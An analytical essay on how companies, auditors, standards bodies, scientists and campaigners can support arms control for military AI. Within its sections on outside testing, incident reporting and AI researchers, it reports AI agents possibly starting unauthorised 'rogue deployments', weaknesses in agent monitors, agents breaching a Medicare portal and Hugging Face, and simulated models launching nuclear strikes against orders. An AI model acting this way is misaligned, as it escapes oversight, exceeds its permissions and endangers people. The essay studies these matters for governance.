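The Seoul frameworks did worse under a stricter test. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, which makes it hard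 to show later that a company broke its commitment.

Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, a group that wants stricter risk management, and they used a benchmark that SaferAI researchers helped write. Few young industries would do well against the standards of nuclear power. The more informative figure is 54 percent, the score a company would get by copying the best practice among its competitors on every criterion. Most companies therefore fall well short of what at least one competitor has already put in writing.

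The study graded the documents but did not check whether companies followed them. California has since given the documents some legal force, with fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. The risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to promise less.

### The chemical industry's experience

Neither study can show whether the promises changed what companies did, because neither compared the companies with similar ones that had promised nothing. Researchers have made that comparison for the chemical industry.

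In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical manufacturers, worried about their reputation and new laws, responded with a program called Responsible Care, which their trade association made a condition of membership. Members agreed to follow codes of practice on pollution, plant safety and other matters. They assessed their own compliance with the codes, and in the program's early years the association did not expel anyone for failing to follow them.

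In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared the program's members with other chemical firms, using a sample of about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's reported releases by toxicity and compared the result with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type. After the program began, members improved more slowly than nonmembers. Because emissions were falling across the industry, a member could still truthfully advertise progress.

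Firms chose whether to join, so the comparison does not prove that membership made any firm worse. Heavier polluters may have joined because they had more need of a good reputation. In a later study with data up to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this and still found that members' plants polluted about 16 percent more than comparable plants. But in separate work they found that members had fewer accidents. One possible reason is that an explosion is visible and costly to the plant's owner, while gradual emissions cuts are easy to put off. If AI is similar, joint promises would do more to prevent embarrassing failures than to restrain profitable sales to armed forces.

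The association began requiring certification by outside auditors in the mid-2000s. Research on the certified program is thinner and has not shown a clear turnaround. By contrast, *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash 2005) found that American plants certified under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard with outside audits, reduced their emissions more than they otherwise would have.

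How auditors are chosen and paid seems to matter a great deal. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran an experiment with 473 of these plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). For a randomly chosen group of plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors had reported many plants as just under the legal limit when they were above it. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

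The experiment is better evidence than the Responsible Care studies because it assigned plants to the new system at random. However, the Gujarat auditors measured against a legal limit, and a regulator could punish the plants. An AI company that gets a bad report usually faces neither a legal limit nor a regulator that can punish it.

### Technical standards

Auditors can at least use a standard to decide what to look for. The best-known one for AI companies is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. ISO and IEC are international federations of national standards bodies, which send experts from companies, universities and government to draft the text and then vote on it. A draft normally passes if two-thirds of the participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, so one country cannot block it as it could in the arms control talks in Geneva. American and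 Chinese experts sit on the same AI committee.

ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, requires a company to assign responsibility, assess how its AI systems affect people, keep records and correct problems. To be certified, a company hires an accredited certifier to check that it does these things, and it may lose its certificate if it stops doing them. Some customers insist on a certificate, which gives companies a commercial reason to follow the standard that they don't have for following a summit declaration.

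The standard places few restrictions on what a company may build. A manufacturer of autonomous weapons could meet its requirements by documenting the risks and managing them carefully. Compliance might make the weapon more reliable, and a defense ministry could ask for it in a contract, but it would not limit the weapon's use.

Some standards also get their force from laws that may exempt military systems. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that follows the official European standards is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. But the act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The European standards bodies also missed their original deadline of April 2025 for completing the standards.

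Engineers have written some guidance specifically for weapons. In 2024, a research group at the IEEE Standards Association, part of a large professional body for engineers, published a framework for keeping humans in charge of decisions throughout the life of an autonomous military system. The framework is advisory, and nobody certifies that systems comply with it.

Smaller groups can work faster on narrower subjects. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, contributed to two standards for testing. STREAM lists what a company should publish so that readers can judge how rigorous its tests were, and so far concentrates on chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators. With both standards, readers can tell a serious test from a weak one, but companies don't have to follow either.

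### Screening orders for DNA

DNA manufacturers have more experience of using shared rules against weapons. Their customers, mostly researchers, send in a genetic sequence and receive the DNA by post. Someone could in principle order the pieces of a dangerous virus this way. In 2009 several leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to compare orders with the sequences of known pathogens and to check who the customer is. The consortium has estimated that its members hold about 80 percent of world capacity.

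The companies wrote these rules and mostly check their own compliance. In 2024, outside researchers connected with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that they had tested the screening by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 had shipped them. The buyer was a legitimate organization, and turning fragments into a live virus takes considerable skill. Even so, the results show that membership in a voluntary scheme is weak evidence that the scheme's checks work.

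Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere found another gap, which they described in *Science* in 2025. AI tools for designing proteins could rewrite the sequences of known toxins so that screening software no longer recognized them, although the proteins might still work. The researchers warned the software's developers privately, and most of them updated their products. On average, the updated software caught about 97 percent of the variants most likely to be dangerous. The process took months and no government had to ratify anything, whereas listing the Novichoks took more than two years.

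A similar scheme for military AI would be harder to run. A DNA supplier checks each order against a list of things that almost no customer has a good reason to buy, and no government objects when it refuses to sell smallpox DNA to an unknown buyer. An AI company receives general requests, most of them harmless, and has no agreed list of forbidden ones. When the customer is a military, the company would also have to refuse a government. DNA screening is therefore a better model for preventing AI from helping terrorists than for limiting how armies use it.

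Even in DNA synthesis, a supplier that does not screen orders can offer cheaper and faster service. The US government tried to remove this advantage in 2024 with a rule that researchers on federal grants should buy only from suppliers that screen. The Trump administration ordered a revision of the rule in May 2025.

### What outside testers can see

Researchers asked for outside audits of AI companies well before the current models existed. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) argued that published principles were of little use unless a company made claims that others could test. At a British summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had reportedly not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary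 safety commitments*).

Outside testers had much more access in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each shared their most capable internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down.

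METR disclosed what it had given up to get this access. Any company could leave without the public finding out and have private information about itself removed. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to protect its relations with the companies. The companies could not veto the final report, and METR called this an improvement on earlier arrangements.

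METR had the same difficulty in a longer study at Anthropic. From August to October, its staff spent over eleven weeks there and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid giving other developers information that might speed them up.

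Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Inspectors under a treaty that limited training would want similar figures. If a company won't show them to an evaluator it invited, it will be very reluctant to show them to a foreign government.

These assessments were still more than a formality. In May, METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and criticized the report's use of a staff survey. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have passed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An outsider with good access can thus tell the public that a company's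 safety argument is weak, but cannot make the company act.

Testers can also find faults that a company has missed. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified the fixes.

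Auditors are some way from being able to catch a company that sets out to deceive them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. At the second, they see more private information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they can rule out any serious deception. In January 2026 the best audits reached only the first level, and the third and fourth were not yet feasible. METR's later work at Anthropic probably went beyond the first level in some respects. Rival governments checking on each other would want something close to the fourth level.

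The tests also go out of date. By late 2025, leading models could already complete many of the tasks METR originally used to measure how long a job AI can do. Most of those tasks take a person eight hours or less. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

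According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators permanent access at the same level as employees. Evaluators could then follow a model through its development instead of visiting for a few weeks. That access alone would not settle what evaluators may publish, or show them how officials use models on classified networks, which Anthropic can't see either.

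Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI, with especially strong requirements for defense. A defense ministry has good reason to agree, since it would learn whether the model is safe to rely on. But the audit would not show other countries what the ministry does with the model.

### Reporting incidents

Outsiders can't test for everything in advance, so they also depend on companies to report what goes wrong. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government found out only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

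By October 16, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported. Outsiders have also investigated some incidents afterward. METR, for example, investigated the involvement of OpenAI agents in the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These disclosures help other developers avoid the same mistakes, but they came too late to help anyone respond at the time.

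The Paris Call, which OpenAI signed in November, would not clearly have changed this. Its signers "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but they did not agree on how soon a company must report or to whom. A three-month delay would therefore be embarrassing but hard to call a breach of the text.

A company may have good reasons to delay disclosing a problem. It may need time to work out what happened, and an early announcement could alert criminals to a security flaw that nobody has fixed. It also has bad reasons, such as fear of lawsuits and lost customers. American aviation gives pilots an incentive to report their mistakes. Since 1976, they have been able to do so in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. If they report within ten days, they can usually avoid a penalty for an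 unintentional violation. AI companies have no equivalent scheme that combines a deadline, a neutral recipient and a reward for reporting.

The delay would be more dangerous if an agent broke into a foreign defense ministry instead of a health portal. The ministry would see an intrusion from an American company's servers and might well blame the American government. Even if the two governments had an incident channel like the one between Washington and Beijing, the American government could not explain the intrusion until the company told it what had happened.

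## Scientists, unofficial diplomacy and campaigns

Governments often depend on outsiders to explain a new technology and suggest what to do about it. During the Cold War, scientists did much of this work. Former officials have also tried out proposals on their counterparts in rival countries, and campaigners have persuaded governments to ban weapons that their armies considered useful.

### What nuclear scientists contributed

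In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. They attended as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The meeting grew into a regular series, the Pugwash Conferences, which shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the physicist Joseph Rotblat, one of their founders.

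Pugwash meetings sometimes influenced official talks directly. In 1962 the United States wanted inspectors on Soviet territory to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union suspected that the inspectors would be spies. That September, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting in London suggested sealed automatic earthquake recorders, or "black boxes", which would reduce the need for visits. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy in December, but the two governments still couldn't agree on how many inspections to hold.

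Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that American experts created much of the shared understanding on which nuclear arms control rested. No two countries had ever fought a nuclear war with each other, so leaders relied on abstract theories instead of experience. Under one theory, missile defenses could be dangerous because a country that felt protected might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through.

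Adler calls the experts an "epistemic community", a network of specialists who share beliefs about how a problem works and what to do about it. They developed their ideas in the 1950s, American officials adopted some of them, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union, partly through meetings like Pugwash. In 1967, when the American defense secretary told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defenses would speed up the arms race, Kosygin was indignant because he thought defenses saved lives. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defenses.

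It is hard to say how much of this change the theory explains. Missile defenses were also expensive and unlikely to stop missiles that carried several warheads each, so both governments had practical reasons to give them up. Adler's account also gives politics a large role, since officials chose which ideas to adopt. Adler and Haas (1992) conclude in *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa* that experts' influence may depend on how far states use their power to promote those experts' ideas.

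Adler found that the nuclear experts were several factions with enough in common to oppose the same rivals. AI researchers, who also disagree about a great deal, might agree on keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons without agreeing on how soon AI will surpass people.

McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, points out that AI experts are closer to commercial interests than nuclear scientists on government programs were. An engineer made rich by a company's shares has a reason to play down dangers that might lead to regulation. Nuclear scientists had conflicts of interest too, since weapons budgets funded many of their laboratories, but they often had security clearances and knew the officials who made policy.

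### AI scientists and the UN panel

Some AI scientists have tried to build a similar community. Western and Chinese researchers have met since October 2023 in a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, they drew up a list of "red lines". They wrote that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, help people design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. The signers included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

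The list shows that prominent scientists in both countries worry about some of the same things. It is less useful for arms control, because it mostly concerns AI systems that escape human control or help criminals. An autonomous weapon that attacked the kind of target its commander intended would not obviously cross any of the lines. The signers also had no power to commit their governments.

The UN's scientific panel on AI has a more official role. Its 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, serve for three years. The General Assembly asked them for a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe a danger but are not supposed to tell governments how to respond.

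The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on July 1, days before governments gathered in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The report describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may be too late if they wait until the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). On September 21 the panel published a brief on that summer's breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

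By comparison, the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to complete each round of reports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that much of this time is spent reviewing drafts, and that governments help set the climate panel's questions and approve its summaries. This process makes the findings harder for those governments to dismiss later. The AI panel's short briefs get less scientific scrutiny, and governments have no such role in them. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In the talks that set up the AI panel, that bloc wanted governments to have a larger role, but richer countries refused.

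Governments agreed that the panel should be independent of technology companies, but four of its 40 members work mainly for large American ones. This may be hard to avoid, because companies build most advanced AI and a panel without industry researchers would know less about the systems it had to assess.

The United States, where many of those systems come from, objects to the panel altogether. An American official quoted by Inquirer said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. The panel has no authority over AI, but a report that the United States rejects in advance is unlikely to become common ground in a negotiation.

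The panel's remit excludes military AI, so the panel can help arms control only indirectly. For example, if it showed that people can't reliably control AI agents in civilian use, armies would have to ask whether they could control similar agents in war.

### Talking to China unofficially

In unofficial diplomacy, or "track two", experts from rival countries discuss security without formally representing their governments. Many are former officials who still know the people in office. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run such talks on military AI since October 2019. They had held 11 rounds by January 2025, when several participants described the talks in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025).

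The participants published nothing for the first few years, which made it easier to speak freely. Early on, each team wrote memos about how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks, thought these memos were among the most useful exercises. If each country believes that the other doesn't understand the dangers, both have a reason to neglect safety and rush their own systems into service. Accurate memos weaken that reason by showing that the other side does understand them.

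The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of them, wrote scenarios about accidents in which nobody could tell whether the faulty system was American or Chinese. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same side. This let them discuss a mistake that might lead to nuclear war without accusing each other of causing it.

A third project was a glossary, published in August 2024. The teams set out and compared what each government's agencies had already published on terms such as "autonomous weapons systems", without trying to agree on one definition of each. The comparison matters because a promise to keep humans in control achieves little if the two sides mean different things by it.

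R. David Edelman, another participant, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability" over what comes out of such talks. Officials can deny any involvement in an idea that goes badly and present one that goes well as their own, which also makes it difficult to prove that the talks had any influence.

Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons is probably the best test of unofficial diplomacy. The table lists the unofficial talks alongside what the governments did.

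| Date | Unofficial talks | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | First round | |
| 2022 | | The United States commits itself to human control |
| November 2023 | | Washington seeks a commitment from China and does not get one, but the two agree to hold official AI talks |
| Early 2024 | Brookings reports that both teams think humans must make the final decision | |
| May 2024 | | Official AI talks in Geneva |
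| August 2024 | Glossary published | |
| November 2024 | | Biden and Xi's statement |

The experts may have helped bring about the presidents' agreement. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* shows that the experts had agreed on the principle months before Biden and Xi did. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, had been a senior Pentagon official under Biden, so the team had contacts in government. In January 2025 Kahl said the participants were "proud" that the two presidents had endorsed the principle. This implies that the talks had helped, but nobody has published a document showing how.

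The American government had already made the commitment alone, so if the talks mattered, it was probably by making Chinese officials more comfortable with it. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* suggests that China may have been wary in 2023 partly because the proposal came from a rival that was giving up nothing new. Chinese officials might have been less suspicious of an idea that Chinese experts had already discussed and accepted.

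In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gives official diplomacy most of the credit for the statement, which he says took more than a year to negotiate. One difficulty was that Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so China had to take a different position from Russia. Sullivan calls unofficial talks valuable but no substitute for official ones.

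Sullivan led the official effort and Brookings ran the unofficial one, so each has a reason to favor their own account. The 2024 talks in Geneva, held after more than four years of unofficial discussion, are some evidence against a large role for the experts. Ryan Hass, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings talks, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different expectations of what it was for.

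The experts can reasonably claim to have shown that well-connected people in China would accept the principle, which gave American officials a good reason to keep asking. Whether China would have agreed without the talks is unknown, and only Chinese records could settle it.

Unofficial talks can also suggest steps that a country can take without an agreement. NTI (2026), an American organization that works on nuclear risks, reported on a 2025 meeting about China and "fail-safe" reviews. In such a review, a country examines its own nuclear forces for ways that an accident, a false warning or a cyberattack could lead to a launch. Participants noted that a review requires no negotiation or verification, and the country can keep the results secret. This makes a review easy to accept, but a rival cannot be sure that it led to any changes.

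### The campaign against landmines

Campaigners work more openly and usually try to embarrass governments as well as inform them. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines began in 1992 with six organizations, several of which had treated mine victims or cleared minefields. More than a thousand groups eventually joined.

When the campaign to ban landmines began, most armies regarded mines as ordinary, useful and legal. Campaigners shifted the debate from the military usefulness of mines to the harm they did to farmers and children years after a war. They collected figures from field hospitals, showed photographs of people who had lost limbs, and published lists of governments that supported or opposed a ban. The Red Cross, which normally prefers quiet diplomacy, campaigned publicly too. It also argued in a study that mines had rarely decided the outcome of a battle, which gave defense ministries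 a military reason to abandon them.

In 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) tightened their rules on mines but did not ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other governments by inviting them to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a ban. Only states that supported a ban could vote in the negotiations, and a two-thirds majority was enough. The United States attended but did not get the exceptions it asked for, including one for Korea. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines and its coordinator, Jody Williams, received that year's Nobel Peace Prize.

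Since 1999 the campaigners have published *Landmine Monitor*, a regular report on which countries make, stockpile, lay and clear mines. Inspectors do this job under other treaties, but the mine treaty has none, so governments have come to rely on the report. Volunteers can do the work because mines leave wounded people and dangerous fields behind. They would have much more trouble finding out whether an officer or a program had chosen a drone's target.

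The ban also seems to have influenced countries that never joined. Open trade in anti-personnel mines has almost stopped. The United States exported none from 1992 until November 2024, when it agreed to send some to Ukraine. But its export ban began five years before the treaty, so the early campaign may deserve more credit than the treaty. Russia, which also never joined, has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022. Disapproval appears to have discouraged countries that had little need of mines but had little effect on Russia, which wanted them for a war.

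Members have begun to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed. Members may withdraw on six months' notice, but a withdrawal does not take effect while the country is at war. Ukraine therefore announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not provide for suspension.

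These departures weaken the claim that a campaign can permanently make a weapon unacceptable. The Red Cross had helped to bring states into the treaty by arguing that mines had little military value. The governments that left had destroyed their stocks and defended the treaty for years, but they changed their minds when they concluded from the war in Ukraine that mines slow down an attacker.

The campaign against cluster munitions followed much the same course. After a CCW conference failed to agree on a ban in 2006, Norway invited willing states to negotiate elsewhere, and they adopted a treaty in 2008. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave it.

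### Why killer robots are a harder subject

Stop Killer Robots started in 2013 with many of the same organizations, some of the same people and unusually strong support from scientists. In 2015 more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter warning of a "military AI arms race" (Sauer 2016, *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*). The campaign lobbies governments, comments on drafts and keeps the counts of supporters that journalists quote. Article 36, one of the groups involved, supplied the phrase "meaningful human control", which diplomats soon adopted as shorthand for what a treaty might require.

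The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer support regulation but think the campaign against autonomous weapons copied earlier campaigns too closely. The campaign first argued that these weapons, like mines, could not tell civilians from fighters. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, the two researchers point out that this argument fails once a machine can make that distinction. A campaign that relied on it would then have given armies a standard for acceptable autonomous weapons.

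Rosert and Sauer also compared the campaign with those against landmines and blinding lasers, and found other differences. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have no equivalent of a photograph of a child who has lost a leg to a mine. Engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon, so there is no single object to ban. The name "killer robots" attracts attention but can make the problem sound like science fiction. In 2020 only 30 states supported a ban, and no government was willing to lead them as Canada and Norway had done.

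They recommended that campaigners make three changes. Campaigners should argue that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They should ask for a duty to keep humans in control instead of a ban on a type of weapon. And they should press the CCW to decide by vote, which its treaty text does not rule out.

The dignity argument has the advantage that better technology can't refute it. It also separates weapons that target people from those that shoot down missiles. But it may not persuade a government that expects to be attacked. Someone could also fairly ask why being killed by an autonomous weapon is less dignified than being killed by a shell that an officer fired at a map reference.

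Part of this analysis is now out of date. After several years of drone warfare in Ukraine, the subject no longer sounds futuristic. The 98 states counted in November 2026 are a looser group than the 30 of 2020, but they make up about half of the world's states. A group led by countries such as Austria and Brazil could plausibly host a conference.

World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* notes that the earlier campaigns each left the CCW after one failed review conference. Stop Killer Robots has now stayed through three, in 2016, 2021 and 2026. Leaving would get it a treaty sooner, but perhaps a less useful one. Many countries that joined the landmine treaty had minefields on their own land, so they could reduce the harm there even if Russia and the United States stayed out, but a country that gives up autonomous weapons does little to protect its own people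 from someone else's.

*Regulating new tools of warfare*, by the Canadian peace organization Project Ploughshares, examined six treaties, including those on mines, cluster munitions and chemical weapons, and found that weaker agreements had preceded all six. This is a case for patience, since the CCW's modest 2026 mandate could also precede a stronger agreement. However, governments eventually adopted all six treaties, so the comparison does not show how many weak agreements were never followed by stronger ones.

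### Should AI researchers lead?

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, want researchers to do more than sign letters. They argue that arms control has reduced great dangers before but has no tools for checking what an AI model will do, and that only AI researchers can build those tools. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory that also does nuclear monitoring, but they write in a personal capacity.

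The best example of scientists helping arms control comes from the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts developed equipment that measured neutrons from the warheads and could tell the two apart without much disruption. Diplomats can't provide this kind of help themselves. Nothing comparable exists for AI, because researchers who study the inner workings of models do not yet have methods that other experts would accept as conclusive.

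Fujimoto and Benz base part of their case on simulations in which language models played national leaders. In one study of five models, all tended to escalate conflicts, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options, though peaceful actions were more common. In a later study of 12 models, some launched nuclear strikes against orders. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that no agreement could realistically be enforced if countries used such models to make military decisions. This conclusion is too strong, because inspectors could still count missiles or ships whatever software was advising the generals. The simulations better support keeping models out of launch decisions.

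Fujimoto and Benz make three main proposals for research. The first is to develop ways of checking military AI, including limits on computing power that would apply only to military systems. Exempting civilian companies would avoid much of the opposition to general limits, but inspectors would again have to distinguish military computing from civilian. They present the link between computing power and military danger as a hypothesis, and testing it would be worthwhile even if no link were found.

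The second proposal is to study how adversaries can cooperate, using simulated negotiations and perhaps AI models as members of international expert communities. Simulations could help negotiators find bargains they had overlooked. Including models among the experts is harder to defend, because the paper itself warns that models may deceive people. Neither the US nor the Chinese government is likely to trust a model that the other has trained.

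The third is to measure whether people are gradually losing control of military decisions as AI takes over more of the work. This seems the most practical of the three, because an army could do it alone. It could record, for example, how often officers reject a system's recommendations and how long they spend on each one. A falling rejection rate might mean the system had improved or the officers had stopped checking, so researchers would also have to insert deliberate errors and see whether officers caught them.

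Fujimoto and Benz admit that the time for AI arms control "may not be now", and they favor confidence-building measures and meetings between experts in the meantime. They say less about how researchers would get access to military systems. An army would have to let researchers study its systems, and a rival would have to accept the findings. Governments can also exclude outsiders, as Russia did when it objected to observers at the CCW, or ignore them, as the United States intends to do with the UN panel.

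Researchers working on AI verification need less government permission to start than the nuclear scientists did. Nobody could practice counting warheads without the cooperation of a government that owned some, but much of the equipment for monitoring AI chips can be built and tested in a commercial data center with the owner's consent. Researchers could therefore have it ready before governments decide they want it.

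## What non-state processes still need from states

SIPRI wants governments to set minimum standards because developers face a collective action problem in which careful developers lose out to careless ones. An example with invented numbers shows what a government can change and how strong its measures have to be.

### Two companies and one contract

Suppose a defense ministry offers $100 million for a model that proposes targets and has no safeguard requiring an officer to review each one. Two companies could supply it, and if both do, they split the money. Each sale also costs both companies $40 million apiece, because customers leave, staff resign and lawmakers turn against the whole industry. The table gives the results in millions of dollars, with company A's first.

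| | B refuses | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 0, 0 | −40, 60 |
| A sells | 60, −40 | −30, −30 |

If B refuses, A makes 60 by selling and nothing by refusing. If B sells, A loses 30 by selling (half the contract, minus 40 for each of the two sales) and 40 by refusing. Whatever B does, A does better by selling, and the same is true for B. So both sell and lose 30 each, although neither would have lost anything if both had refused.

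Suppose the legislature fines any company that leaves out the safeguard. To deter companies, the expected fine has to exceed $60 million, the most a company can gain by leaving it out. If inspectors catch only one breach in three, the fine itself has to exceed $180 million. With an expected fine of only $30 million, each company would sell if the other refused but not if the other sold, so one of them would probably end up with the whole contract.

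A legal duty tied to a license could work with weaker inspections. If a company would lose $500 million of other business over a breach, slightly more than a 12 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter it.

The simplest solution would be for the ministry to ask for the safeguard. A company that left it out would sell nothing, and two companies that included it would earn $50 million each. But a ministry that wants the unrestricted model has no reason to ask for it.

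*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five things that help companies cooperate: trust, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a company that cooperates when its rivals don't, small gains for a company that doesn't cooperate when its rivals do, and large shared losses if none of them cooperate. Governments can reduce the gains from not cooperating by fining companies. Buying only from companies that cooperate also reduces those gains, and it protects these companies from losing government contracts to rivals that don't cooperate.

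Companies can sometimes hold back from racing to develop AI without government help. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI. As the leading model gets further ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes more likely. Racing is the only stable outcome when the danger is low, and restraint is the only stable outcome when it is high. At intermediate levels, both are stable.

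*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds the same three ranges in a simpler race, which *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) also uses. In each round, a company advances one step by working safely or one and a half steps by cutting corners, but if it cuts corners it may lose everything it has won. If each company either always works safely or always cuts corners, the outcome in which they all work safely becomes stable only once cutting corners carries about a 51 percent chance of losing everything. It becomes the only stable outcome at about 92 percent. These figures follow from the payoffs the researchers chose and do not estimate any real risk.

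In both models, the danger falls on the companies that create it. But a bad targeting model mostly harms people who neither built nor bought it. Askell and colleagues expected companies to spend too little on preventing this kind of harm, and looked to liability law and regulation to correct that. However, a family whose house is bombed by mistake can rarely sue a foreign software company. Self-interest is therefore least likely to make companies show restraint in the uses of AI that arms control is about.

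Countries face the same problem, except that they compete for military advantage instead of the contract, and nobody can impose the fine. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that a country benefits when others restrict dangerous AI, and that it could sign an agreement and then continue in secret through classified programs or private companies. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when rivals can hide their progress for a while, and they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, this finding is discouraging, because governments hide more than companies do.

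### What companies and campaigners cannot supply

Companies, researchers and campaigners cannot compel anyone to take part. A standards body can withdraw a company's certificate, but the company can keep selling without it. Only a government can fine the company, revoke its license or search its offices.

Non-state processes also depend on governments for classified knowledge. A company alone cannot properly test whether its model reveals how to build a nuclear weapon, because the people who could judge the answers work with classified information. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile. In August 2025 the company reported that the two had built a filter to distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, with 96 percent accuracy in early tests. No comparable arrangement lets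 outsiders see how armies use AI in classified programs.

A supplier can decline to sell a targeting model, but it has no authority over soldiers. Only the army can order an officer to spend more than a few seconds on each target. No company or campaign can promise one government that another will hold back. Scientists from rival countries can agree on what such a promise should contain, but their governments have to make it.

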